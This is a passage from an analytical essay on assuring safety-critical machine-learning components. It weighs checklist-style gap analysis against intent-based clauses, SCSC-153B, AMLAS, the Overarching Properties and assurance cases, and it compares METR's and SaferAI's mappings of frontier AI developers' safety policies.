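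These numbers don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have sent the notices by email, which the law allows, or put the reports where the students could not find them. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers machine learning software if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight would need an audit. *Null Compliance* refers to this situation in its title, since outsiders can't tell a company that broke the law from one the law doesn't cover.

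Employers have an incentive to stay outside the law's scope. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might provide grounds for one. This could also explain why the published results look so good, since employers with worse results may have kept them private. Audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study's 13 distinct audit reports contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8.

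Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that an audit could meet the legal requirements and still show little about bias, partly because of missing data. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening tool, the impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. But if another 20 applicants who did not state their sex were all women and none passed, the women's pass rate was really 40 out of 120 and the ratio was 0.67.

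The prescribed measurement can also miss the decision that matters. For tools that score applicants, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did so, the ratio of the two rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. This resembles the code coverage that a neural network can reach with a single image, but here the employer need not have exploited anything, because the rules specified a measurement that may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores.

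New York City's Local Law 144 also offers some evidence about assessors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its report called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor complaint handling, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The inaccurate reviews show that the assessors did their work badly, but not that they were counting when they should have been judging risk.

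There are also signs of excessive confidence. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that the law would make companies prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which it never required. They also found that employers and vendors overstated what the audits were. But later news coverage was much more critical, and the researchers did not measure whether applicants or managers trusted a tool more because of its audit.

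This evidence about gap analysis is all indirect. Local Law 144 is a disclosure law, and many of its problems arise because it lets employers decide whether it applies and sets no minimum result. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can't avoid certification by describing its software differently, and the authority can refuse approval. The clearest parallel with gap analysis is that a measurement can satisfy a rule without providing the information the rule was meant to obtain.

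### What lists do well

Employers published the New York audits in different places and formats, so Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours finding them and extracting the results. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team recommends standard formats and a central collection, in other words a more uniform checklist. An assessor comparing two pedestrian detectors would likewise benefit from the same clauses in the same order.

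Lists also expose omissions. Of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study, 20% had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. These gaps were visible because the rules required a figure for each group, whereas an auditor writing freely could have left those groups out without leaving a blank. Similarly, the Nimrod's hazard log recorded that nobody had dealt with H73, and the failure lay with the people who didn't read the log or act on it.

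Adler and Klaes favour assurance cases, so their concessions to checklists carry some weight. In discussions they summarise, experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies raised several difficulties with assurance cases. There are no agreed criteria for accepting a case, so different auditors may reach different conclusions about the same one. Writing or auditing a case for a learned component requires knowledge of both safety engineering and data science, and people with a strong background in both are extremely rare. A checklist needs less reasoning, so it can be faster and cheaper. An assessor who has little time and no training in machine learning may find more problems with a good checklist than with an argument that only a specialist could challenge.

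A checklist can also set a minimum standard. For example, it can require even careless manufacturers to show that the installed version of their detector is the one they tested. Careful manufacturers might then do no more than the minimum, but that risk depends on whether anyone presents the minimum as sufficient.

The gap analyses discussed so far generally don't encourage checklist compliance. Even the Level D analysis, which comes closest, covers only low-criticality software. A reader can still treat a list of gaps as a list of sufficient conditions, but the analysts mostly did not.

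### Checklists and unsettled technology

People in aviation have been debating whether new approval methods should fit the way companies already show compliance. One method under debate is the Overarching Properties, three general properties that a developer can argue a system has instead of meeting a fixed list of objectives. In *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), Daw and Holloway reject the idea that these properties need to be compatible with checklist-based compliance.

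Daw and Holloway use "checklist" broadly, for any method in which a developer shows compliance by meeting goals set in advance. DO-178C is a checklist in this sense. At the start of a project, the developer and the authority negotiate how the developer will meet the objectives, but not the objectives themselves. Later, the developer shows that it carried out the agreed activities. Daw and Holloway consider this approach efficient and effective in mature fields, where people agree on both the objectives and the means.

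For a new technology, there may be no such agreement. The developer then also has to propose and justify the objectives, and the authority has to assess that argument. Daw and Holloway expect this to require new regulatory processes and a change in industry culture. The group that developed the properties spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product had them. Case studies showed deficiencies in that approach, so the group published the properties without the criteria.

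Daw and Holloway argue for a framework that Holloway helped to develop, and they present no data on how checklists perform. But their distinction explains what is unusual about a gap analysis, which takes objectives that experts agreed on for programmed software and applies them to learned components, for which no comparable agreement exists. A reader may trust the whole table because of the earlier agreement and not notice which rows it no longer supports. A tick is enough for version control, which is as settled for a neural network as for a speed limiter, but somebody still has to argue that the objective for choosing training images is the right one.

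### Features that make misuse more or less likely

A recorded warrant would help with several of these problems. If the recorded reason for data review is to find groups of people the detector may miss, half a page on the size of the data set clearly doesn't close the gap. Warrants can also become boilerplate, so somebody with the right knowledge has to challenge them. Kelly lists a shortage of people who can do this as a common trap in safety cases. The Nimrod's independent adviser was supposed to do it but approved the work without reading it.

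Analysts should state the scope of a gap analysis next to its result, including which parts of the standard they examined, at what integrity level, and with what assumptions about the component. If the first page gives a percentage and the scope appears only in a later chapter, readers will quote the number without its limits, as happened with the 40% figure for ISO 26262.

Analysts can also discourage counting by leaving out the total and listing the open gaps with the worst possible consequences first. They can use a separate verdict for clauses that a network meets trivially, such as those on code coverage. Adding a few rows for known hazards that match no clause would remind readers that the safety work extends beyond the standard's list.

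Hazard H73 went from "Open" to "Tolerable" on a basis the review called manifestly inadequate. Its history suggests that a gap analysis is safer if a gap stays open until somebody adds new evidence, and if the table records who closed it and why. After retraining the pedestrian detector, engineers should reopen every verdict that depended on the old weights, including those on data and testing, but the verdict on version control can stand.

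## Proposed replacements and whether they avoid the same faults

Recording warrants and reopening verdicts would improve a gap analysis, but it would still use the old clauses. Several groups have proposed changing the clauses. The mildest proposal rewords them, and the most radical replaces the list with the developer's argument that the system is safe. Each has to handle the choice of baseline, hazards that no clause mentions, and the temptation to tick boxes better than a gap analysis does.

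### Clauses restated by intent

Salay and colleagues proposed that ISO 26262 replace its rule about variable names with a requirement to use "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. A C programmer could comply by following the old naming rule, while a team building a pedestrian detector might use heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Other code-specific clauses would likewise state a technique's intent and maturity but omit its details.

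The reworded clause is an improvement on "N/A". Marking the naming rule "N/A" leaves the developer of a neural network with nothing to do, even though people find a network much harder to understand than a program with badly named variables. The reworded clause requires the developer to address that difficulty.

The proposal doesn't say who would decide which techniques count as "accepted". If a committee decided, it would probably publish a list, and developers would have a checklist again. If each assessor decided, one might accept heatmaps and another refuse them. If developers decided, they would have a reason to choose the cheapest technique. Requiring mature techniques narrows the choice, but few techniques for understanding networks have a long record of use. A heatmap that highlights a pedestrian in one image doesn't show why the detector misses a person in a wheelchair in the next.

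Somebody also has to decide how general the intent should be. Clarity helps developers find bugs, and finding bugs helps them make software safe. A clause that required "techniques that help to find errors" would let a developer replace clarity with more testing. A clause that required only "safe software" would exclude no technology, but it would also give no guidance, so the developer would have to supply the whole argument. Most of the other replacements set more general requirements.

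Rewording also keeps the old list as the source of intents. Part 6 has no clause on training data, so rewording Part 6 will not produce one. Experts do not even agree on the intent of many DO-178C objectives.

### Objectives written for autonomous systems

A working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, wrote its own list of objectives from scratch, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). Some objectives concern a single computation, such as classifying an image. Others concern how a system combines computations and tolerates their faults, or what the whole vehicle should and should not do.

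One objective is that "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour", which Part 6 of ISO 26262 doesn't cover. Groups of objectives for the whole vehicle cover people, the environment and other things the system interacts with, so an analyst at least has a reason to ask what the van's driver will do. Each objective comes with examples of ways to meet it and a discussion of how it contributes to safety, which is close to the warrant that DO-178C mostly leaves out.

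The 2019 version of the list covered only computations. The group added the rest in 2020, and people then applied the objectives to a number of projects. As a result, the group clarified one objective, under which the developer must now define acceptably safe behaviour for the vehicle, and found that it could delete the next one.

It also corrected an objective that referred to "training, test and verification data". That wording suited supervised learning, in which people label examples in advance, but not reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The 2020 list was biased towards one style of learning, so new objectives can have the same fault as ISO 26262, which was biased towards one style of programming. The group corrected the wording in only two years, though, while the DO-178C committee took almost seven to update its standard.

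The Safety Critical Systems Club group does not consider its objectives "proven through use", and it says it is often unclear how best to satisfy an objective or how to show that it has been met. The justification for the objectives is still more theoretical than practical, and part of it consists of comparisons with other lists. For one comparison, the group looked for an objective to match each question in the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, a checklist for developers. It found none for the question of whether the developer's definition of fairness is a common one, and it put many other questions, such as those on staff training and ethics review, outside its scope. It concluded that the comparison had revealed no significant shortcomings. But this is another clause-by-clause comparison, and it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both lists.

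Some objectives contain words such as "appropriate", and the group expects users to explain and justify how they interpret such words. This partly answers the question that the 2017 proposal left open. The developer proposes an interpretation, but an assessor still has to judge it.

An appendix is easier to follow and much more like a checklist. It lists activities for the computation objectives at two levels of criticality, "Basic" and "Very High". At both levels, the developer checks typical samples of the data. At "Very High", the developer also checks that the data include "rare but important" events, which is the check most likely to show that people in wheelchairs are missing. The difference is defensible because the group intends "Basic" for situations of little consequence, such as when a reliable monitor supervises the computation. But a developer who wrongly chose "Basic" could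 complete the table without checking for rare events.

In the appendix, the group also brings back parts of the old baseline. For the most critical uses, it asks for software development equivalent to Level A of DO-178C, which makes sense for the ordinary code that runs a network. It also asks for tests that cover internal features such as neuron activation, despite Goodloe's objection to such coverage. The group put these tables in an appendix because it has less confidence in them than in the objectives.

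SCSC-153B leaves organisation-wide matters, such as staff competence, to a company's existing safety management. Much of what went wrong at Uber, including its safety culture and supervision of operators, would probably fall outside the objectives.

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is narrower. It takes the developer through the assurance of a learned component in stages, from safety requirements and data to training, verification and deployment. It starts from how people build learned components, so the first criticism of gap analysis doesn't apply. But a method for one component can be no better than the safety requirements it begins with. If the hazard analysis of the van overlooked driver complacency, careful work on the detector's data won't correct the omission.

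Specialists also have not settled on one way to structure the argument for a learned component. Adler and Klaes note that their approach differs from AMLAS. A research project was examining how far the two could fit together.

### The Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties go back to an FAA workshop in December 2015, where the participants wanted to generalise the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems into a few "meta-objectives". Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the three that resulted:

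- Intent: the record of what the product should do is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- Correctness: the product is correct with respect to that record, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require "has no unacceptable impact".

The desired behaviour includes every need and constraint that stakeholders express or that comes from regulations or the safety assessment. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. For the van's speed limiter, Intent means the written rule about speed, switch and pedal is correct and complete. Correctness means the software follows that rule, including when a sensor signal is missing. Innocuity means any extra function, such as switching the limiter off in reverse gear, does not compromise safety.

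Nothing in these statements is specific to code, so rules about variable names and statement coverage disappear. Daw and Holloway point out that existing standards already aim for products that are properly specified, do what they should and do nothing they shouldn't. The properties also inherit the assumption that the desired behaviour can be fully specified. Engineers need a complete record of that behaviour to show Intent, and nobody can write one for a pedestrian detector. One of the two assumptions that Holloway lets developers state without justifying is that stakeholders have the knowledge to express the desired behaviour. He would make this a requirement if the assumption proved wrong, but for pedestrian detection it is already doubtful.

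Intent fills one gap in DO-178C, which never directly requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete. But the properties do not help anyone find hazards. A safety assessment must exist and cover the whole product, but carrying it out is explicitly outside the properties. If the assessment identifies driver complacency, Intent requires a record of what the product must do about it, but none of the three properties would reveal that hazard if the assessment missed it.

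Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the properties to be sufficient. From 2016, supporters challenged doubters to describe a product that had all three and still should not be approved, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a critic points to a hazard that everyone overlooked, a defender can reply that the safety assessment was inadequate or that the stakeholders did not know enough. Using the properties already assumes an adequate assessment and sufficiently informed stakeholders.

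### The battery monitor

Daw and Holloway summarise an attempt to apply the properties to a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The team established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data did not represent the conditions of use well enough.

A shortage of data can affect the first two properties in different ways. Suppose the data include very few old batteries. If the engineers use the data as part of their record of what the monitor should do, the record is incomplete. If they also test the network on similar data, they can't show that it gives the right answers for old batteries.

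Innocuity concerns only the parts of a product that the record does not require. Estimating the battery's health is the monitor's required function, so a wrong estimate counts against Correctness, not Innocuity, however much harm it does. Holloway's informal summary of Innocuity, that the product "does not cause harm", is broader than the formal statement. A manager who read only the summary could misread the result for Innocuity as showing that the monitor is safe.

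A product needs all three properties for approval, so the team's main finding was that it needed better data or a more modest claim. The monitor was a Level D case, and Dmitriev and colleagues had concluded that a network can meet every applicable DO-178C objective at that level. Applying the properties therefore exposed a weakness that a table of satisfied objectives could have hidden. However, this is a single case, which supporters of the properties describe in a few lines. Careful analysts can also notice thin data without the properties, as the runway-sign team did when it tagged its images.

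The properties are easier to apply when someone can specify the correct answer. Another case study examined a collision-avoidance network that imitates a validated table of decisions. The table can supply the record that the Intent property requires. The assurance argument combined formal verification with safety nets that operate during flight.

### From fixed criteria to arguments

In 2017 and 2018, the group behind the properties tried to write two kinds of criteria. Direct criteria would establish whether a particular product had the properties, and indirect criteria would establish whether a developer's proposed processes would lead to products that had them. After case studies by a European project called RESSAC found deficiencies in both, the group turned to explicit arguments, so the 71 objectives of Level A were not reduced to three properties and a short set of criteria for assessing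 them.

Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, describe an OPRA as a way to document reasons so that the parties can negotiate towards agreement. An authority can't negotiate well unless its staff can recognise a bad argument. Wasson and Holloway treat training and full-scale industrial use as work still to be done. In 2019, Holloway thought it was too soon to know whether evaluation by argument would work in practice.

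A company could also adopt the properties and still work from the old checklist. Holloway suggests that a company trying the properties for the first time could propose compliance with an existing document as its process for ensuring them. This is a sensible way to start, and the properties were never meant to abolish DO-178C, but the company might do the same work as before and only relabel it under the three properties.

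### Assurance cases

An argument about the Overarching Properties always has the same conclusion, but in an assurance case the developer can choose a claim that suits the system and argue for it from evidence. For example, the developer could use test results and design records to argue that the van's automatic braking is acceptably safe on city streets.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step in the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Suppose the developer claims that the detector recognises enough pedestrians throughout its operational design domain, and supports this by showing that it recognises enough in daylight, at night and in rain. These results suggest the conclusion but do not guarantee it, because the domain may include snow. To make the step deductive, the developer must add and support a claim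 that the three conditions cover the whole domain. A reviewer can then challenge that specific claim. If the developer can't support it yet, Bloomfield and Rushby would leave it in the argument so that the gap stays visible.

Deductive steps move the uncertainty of machine learning, without removing it, from the reasoning to the claims and evidence, where people can examine it. For example, nobody can prove that a list of road conditions is complete, but a false claim of completeness is easier to notice than an omission.

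Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Let c be the claim and e the evidence. They discuss a measure that compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Full code coverage is practically certain whether or not a detector has dangerous unintended behaviour. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and coverage has a weight of (1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0 as evidence that the detector has no such behaviour. If a detector that recognises people with umbrellas passes a test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes it 5% of the time, a pass has a weight of (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 as evidence that the detector recognises them. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers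 on these probabilities, but even a rough comparison shows when a network meets a clause too easily.

The same question can show that a claim is too vague. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if given enough attempts, so "passed N tests" is weak evidence of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby replace it with the claim that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and had no other failures. A team that kept retraining its detector until it passed would find that claim harder to make.

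Doubt accumulates over a long argument, which a table of ticks doesn't show. If the steps are deductive and the supporting claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each claim. With 20 claims at 98% each, it is about 67%. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in more general ways and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that deductive steps make their own calculation a much simpler special case, but someone still has to assign a confidence to each claim.

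### Arguing for the chosen measures

Adler and Klaes, reporting on the German project ExamAI, propose that developers of learned components should both choose measures for the particular system and argue that they are sufficient, instead of taking them from a table for the integrity level.

In the proposed outline, the developer of the van's braking system would first show that conventional software could hardly do the detector's job. The developer would then reduce the consequences of the detector's mistakes as far as reasonably practicable, perhaps with plausibility checks on its output. For the detector itself, the developer would have to support the claims that it has reduced the probability of dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability meets a target. The developer would therefore have to meet the target no matter how much work it had done,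 and would still have to make any easy improvements after meeting it.

A numerical target improves on Salay and Czarnecki's new clauses, but it leaves open what the number should be. At the strictest integrity levels, the rest of the vehicle must make up for the detector's lower reliability, and the developer has to argue that it does.

An explicit argument also makes assumptions easier to find. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if the workers' clothing lets enough heat through, so the machine's safety may depend on what people wear. They would also use measurements to check assumptions while the system is in service. If the argument for the van assumes that electric scooters are rare, the company can count how many its vans encounter.

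Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could turn the first few steps of a standard argument into legal requirements. Developers would again have a list of objectives, but this list would come with the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit.

### Leveson's objections

Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, has objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias and can become paperwork. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. They may also write the case after the main design decisions, too late to change much. The Nimrod's safety case fits both objections.

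Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since the people who write a case are trying to support the system. Outside reviewers help, but they usually get involved only periodically and mostly towards the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to search from the start for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each one. A defeater may show that the evidence is too weak, for instance if the team tested the detector only in summer. It may also contradict a claim outright, as when a driver reports that the van failed to brake for a child. A second team can go further and write a countercase, which argues that the system is not safe and needs only one strong objection to succeed.

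Writing a countercase is a good remedy for looking only for supporting evidence, but a less convincing one for neglect. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the record of defeaters with a hazard log, and the Nimrod's hazard log contained the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. A countercase will help only if its writers have enough time and independence, and if somebody with authority reads it. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had yet to evaluate how useful countercases were. They reported some success in training engineers and managers with their ideas, but no comparison with other methods. Researchers could compare countercases with ordinary review by planting flaws in an assurance case, then asking some teams to review it and others to write a countercase.

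To reduce paperwork, Bloomfield and Rushby propose starting the assurance case along with the design, accepting that it will be incomplete for a while, and no longer collecting evidence "just in case". This removes evidence that carries no weight, but deductive steps often need additional claims and evidence, so the finished case may not be any shorter. They also admit that they have seen existing assurance cases "floundering" when engineers apply them to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

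STPA avoids some of the bias because it starts from losses. But a regulator must eventually decide whether people may use the system, and a list of possible accidents isn't enough to decide that. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, a project on automated road vehicles, recommend assurance cases with more emphasis on reasoning and evidence, and suggest STPA as one way to work out the safety requirements. They would start from the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, before assigning requirements to the vehicle and its components. An assurance case has no procedure of its own for finding hazards, so it needs an analysis such as STPA.

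### Two regulators, two routes

Regulators have to decide about particular aircraft before researchers have settled any of these questions. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare how Europe's EASA and the American FAA approach this. EASA writes general guidance before approving applications, while the FAA starts with individual applications and expects broader standards to follow. At the time of the comparison, EASA had not yet formally approved a learned component, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

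EASA's guidance introduces "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. It adds a second V for this work to the conventional V-model, forming a W. Applicants must set quality requirements for their data, document how they produced each version of a model, and test it on independent data. At first, EASA will accept only models trained on labelled data before use, and none at the two highest integrity levels. It also does not allow less rigour merely because a learned component is a small part of a larger system. That could be a problem for the runway-sign team, which uses two Level D networks to reach Level C.

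Writing the guidance first tells applicants what to expect, but a regulator can ask for something that nobody yet knows how to provide. One EASA objective calls for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises to new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a research project, MLEAP, that was still investigating practical ways to demonstrate such bounds. Code coverage has the opposite problem, because a network achieves it too easily.

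The FAA's main example is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a Level D function, which only gives advice, so that the company and the FAA could work out what evidence they needed without much risk. Collins described the network, the conditions of use, the training data and the test results. The FAA then approved an "issue paper", which records an agreed way to show compliance and applies under several of the agency's equipment standards.

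This route produces requirements that at least one real product can meet. But an agreement about cruising altitudes may not help much with harder cases. The cruising-altitude function has a kind of specification that a pedestrian detector lacks, because the original algorithm can supply a correct answer for any input. If developers bring their easiest applications first, the FAA will learn most about the components that already fit the old standards best. Later applicants may also copy the first agreement's requirements, although their networks have different weaknesses.

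Both regulators still use conventional methods as their baseline. The FAA considers new methods only where existing ones are clearly insufficient, and EASA wants confidence equivalent to that from conventional development. Both also begin with models that do not change in service. They differ mainly in who first proposes what counts as good evidence. EASA has to do this before it has seen many products, while an FAA applicant has to justify its own evidence and persuade the agency to accept it.

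### The replacements against the three criticisms

| Replacement | Is the old standard still the baseline? | Does it help to find hazards that no clause mentions? | Can people still tick boxes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses restated by intent | Yes. The old list still supplies the intents. | No. Somebody has to add new clauses. | Yes, once a committee publishes a list of accepted techniques. |
| SCSC-153B | Mostly not, except for the conventional software and hardware around the learned component. | Partly. It has objectives on people and surroundings, but leaves out the organisation. | Yes, especially with the tables of activities, although users must justify words such as "appropriate". |
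| AMLAS | No. It starts from the development of a learned component. | Only if a hazard analysis of the whole system supplies the right safety requirements. | Yes, if developers treat finishing a stage as the goal. |
| Overarching Properties | Partly. They generalise its goals and still assume that people can record the behaviour they want. | No. A separate safety assessment has to find the hazards. | Less easily, because somebody has to assess an argument, but a company may propose an old checklist as its process. |
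| Assurance cases | No, unless the developer builds the argument around an existing standard. | Not alone. They need a method such as STPA, though a claim of completeness gives reviewers something to challenge. | Yes, as the Nimrod showed. Countercases make it harder if independent people write them and somebody acts on them. |

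## Mapping risk standards onto frontier developers' safety policies

Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, have no equivalent of DO-178C. Analysts who want to compare these developers' work with established safety practice therefore usually compare a developer's frontier safety policy, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, with another document about management. That document may be a general account of risk management, a regulatory code or a list of what such policies tend to contain. The analyst records whether the developer has promised something, such as letting outsiders test its safeguards, but does not check any particular model against a requirement.

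Most of these policies have an if-then form, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes in two parts. The developer first states the conditions in which it would be too dangerous to continue without more protection, usually as levels of capability. It then commits to adding that protection, or to stopping, if a model reaches one of those levels. Anthropic, which develops Claude, adopted the first such policy in September 2023. One threshold in a later version is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

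### Two mappings of the same twelve policies

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, publishes the simpler of two mappings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) described what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. The December 2025 edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers twelve companies and nine elements:

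- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards for deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities
- a timetable for evaluations
- accountability
- updates to the policy

For each element, METR lists the companies whose policies include it and quotes relevant passages, but judges only whether the element is present or absent. All twelve policies include deployment safeguards, accountability and updates. The least common element, evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, appears in seven.

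Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the same companies much more strictly. They did the work at SaferAI, which assesses AI developers' risk management. They took their 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the policy never mentions the subject, to 100%. A score of 25% means the company has partly addressed the subject but gives few details. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

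Stelling and colleagues accepted only the text of each policy as evidence. An earlier SaferAI assessment had also counted research papers and the reports that companies publish with their models. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, along with suggestions for improvement.

The following table adds up METR's entries for each company and compares the total with the overall score from Stelling and colleagues.

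| Developer | METR: elements present, out of nine | Stelling and colleagues: overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two columns rank the policies in roughly the same order, but a policy with all nine elements can score anywhere from 18% to 34%. One reason is that METR counts an intention to set up oversight as accountability, so every company has that element. Stelling and colleagues looked for particular arrangements, and found that eight of the twelve policies do not mention an executive risk officer and seven do not mention internal audit. METR does not present its list as a grade, and its index of the policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,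 warns readers not to treat a listing as an endorsement.

The percentages look more precise, but they depend on weights that the team chose. The overall score is the average of four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it scores 49% on governance against OpenAI's 35%. On the other three dimensions, OpenAI's average is about 3.3 points higher. If governance has weight w and the other dimensions share the rest equally, Anthropic's lead is

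14w − 3.3(1 − w)

This is negative when w is below about 0.19, so giving governance a weight of 15% instead of 25% would put OpenAI first. Nobody has evidence showing which weight is right.

The choice of evidence matters as much. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their policies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) instead proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria. The same policy could therefore receive nine out of nine, 20% or a letter grade, depending on the assessment.

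### Whether the practices of older industries fit

The first form of the baseline criticism is that a standard from another industry may be the wrong measure. Risk tolerance is a good test case because Campos and colleagues build their whole framework on it.

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a developer will accept. Campos and colleagues would turn it into two measurable thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards work. Once a developer has fixed the tolerance and knows the model's capability, the minimum performance of the safeguards follows. Suppose the tolerance T is a 1% chance per year of a certain kind of attack, and a model without safeguards would raise the chance to R. If safeguards that block a share b of misuse reduce the risk in proportion, they are good enough when

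b ≥ 1 − T/R

If R is 10%, the safeguards must block 90% of misuse. If a more capable model raises R to 50%, they must block 98%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer that sets a capability threshold also has to say how much misuse the safeguards must block once a model crosses it, and why that is sufficient.

In aviation, the tolerance for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. No frontier safety policy contains anything comparable. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance that outsiders could check.

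The companies may not be solely at fault for this, because in aviation the regulator sets the figure, and Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should in principle do the same for AI. Companies therefore lose marks under the criterion for not doing the regulator's job. A fair reply is that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk and can at least state it.

The other reason is that nobody can measure R for a kind of attack that has never happened. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys, in which experts estimate how much a model that can do a given task would raise the chance of a given attack. These estimates could be badly wrong. If the experts say 10% and the true figure is 50%, safeguards that block 90% of misuse leave a risk of 5%, five times the tolerance, even though the company has met all of the framework's requirements.

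Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and take some account of this problem. They combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling". The ceiling is 75% for governance (median 20%) but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation (median 17%). One explanation they offer is that good governance practices exist but most companies have not adopted them, while good methods of analysing these risks may not exist yet. Analyses of software standards needed a similar distinction for the verdict "not applicable".

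*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) allows for the distinction in its layout. For each part of risk management, it describes what the work involves, what developers and standards do now, what makes the work harder for frontier AI, and which problems remain open. A table of percentages would be easier to interpret if it had columns for the last two.

Governance criteria are the easiest to transfer, since the case for them doesn't depend on the technology. Nobody at Uber watched its operators closely enough, and the Nimrod's independent adviser approved work without reading it. A company with a frontier model likewise needs people who can object to a release and don't depend on the team that wants it. It is less clear that the arrangements in the criteria achieve this. G42 scores 90% for a risk committee made up of named senior roles, but a score based on its policy can't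 show whether that committee would refuse a release.

### What current policies all omit

A baseline taken from companies' own policies should fit the technology better, but it has the opposite weakness, because a list of common elements will never include one that no policy contains. METR's list has no element for discovering unknown kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies and found that nine omit this element and the other three barely cover it. They could find the omission because their criteria came from outside the industry.

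The peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get by copying the best passage on every subject from its competitors, has the same limitation. That company would score 54% overall, but at most 10% on discovering unknown kinds of risk and zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, because no company makes that promise.

This kind of baseline also changes when the companies change their policies. OpenAI's first policy included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, and its current one does not. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026 with a long public explanation. METR's December 2025 edition lists Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development because that edition used version 2.2. If every company dropped such conditions, a new list of common elements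 would drop them too, and the policies would match it as well as before.

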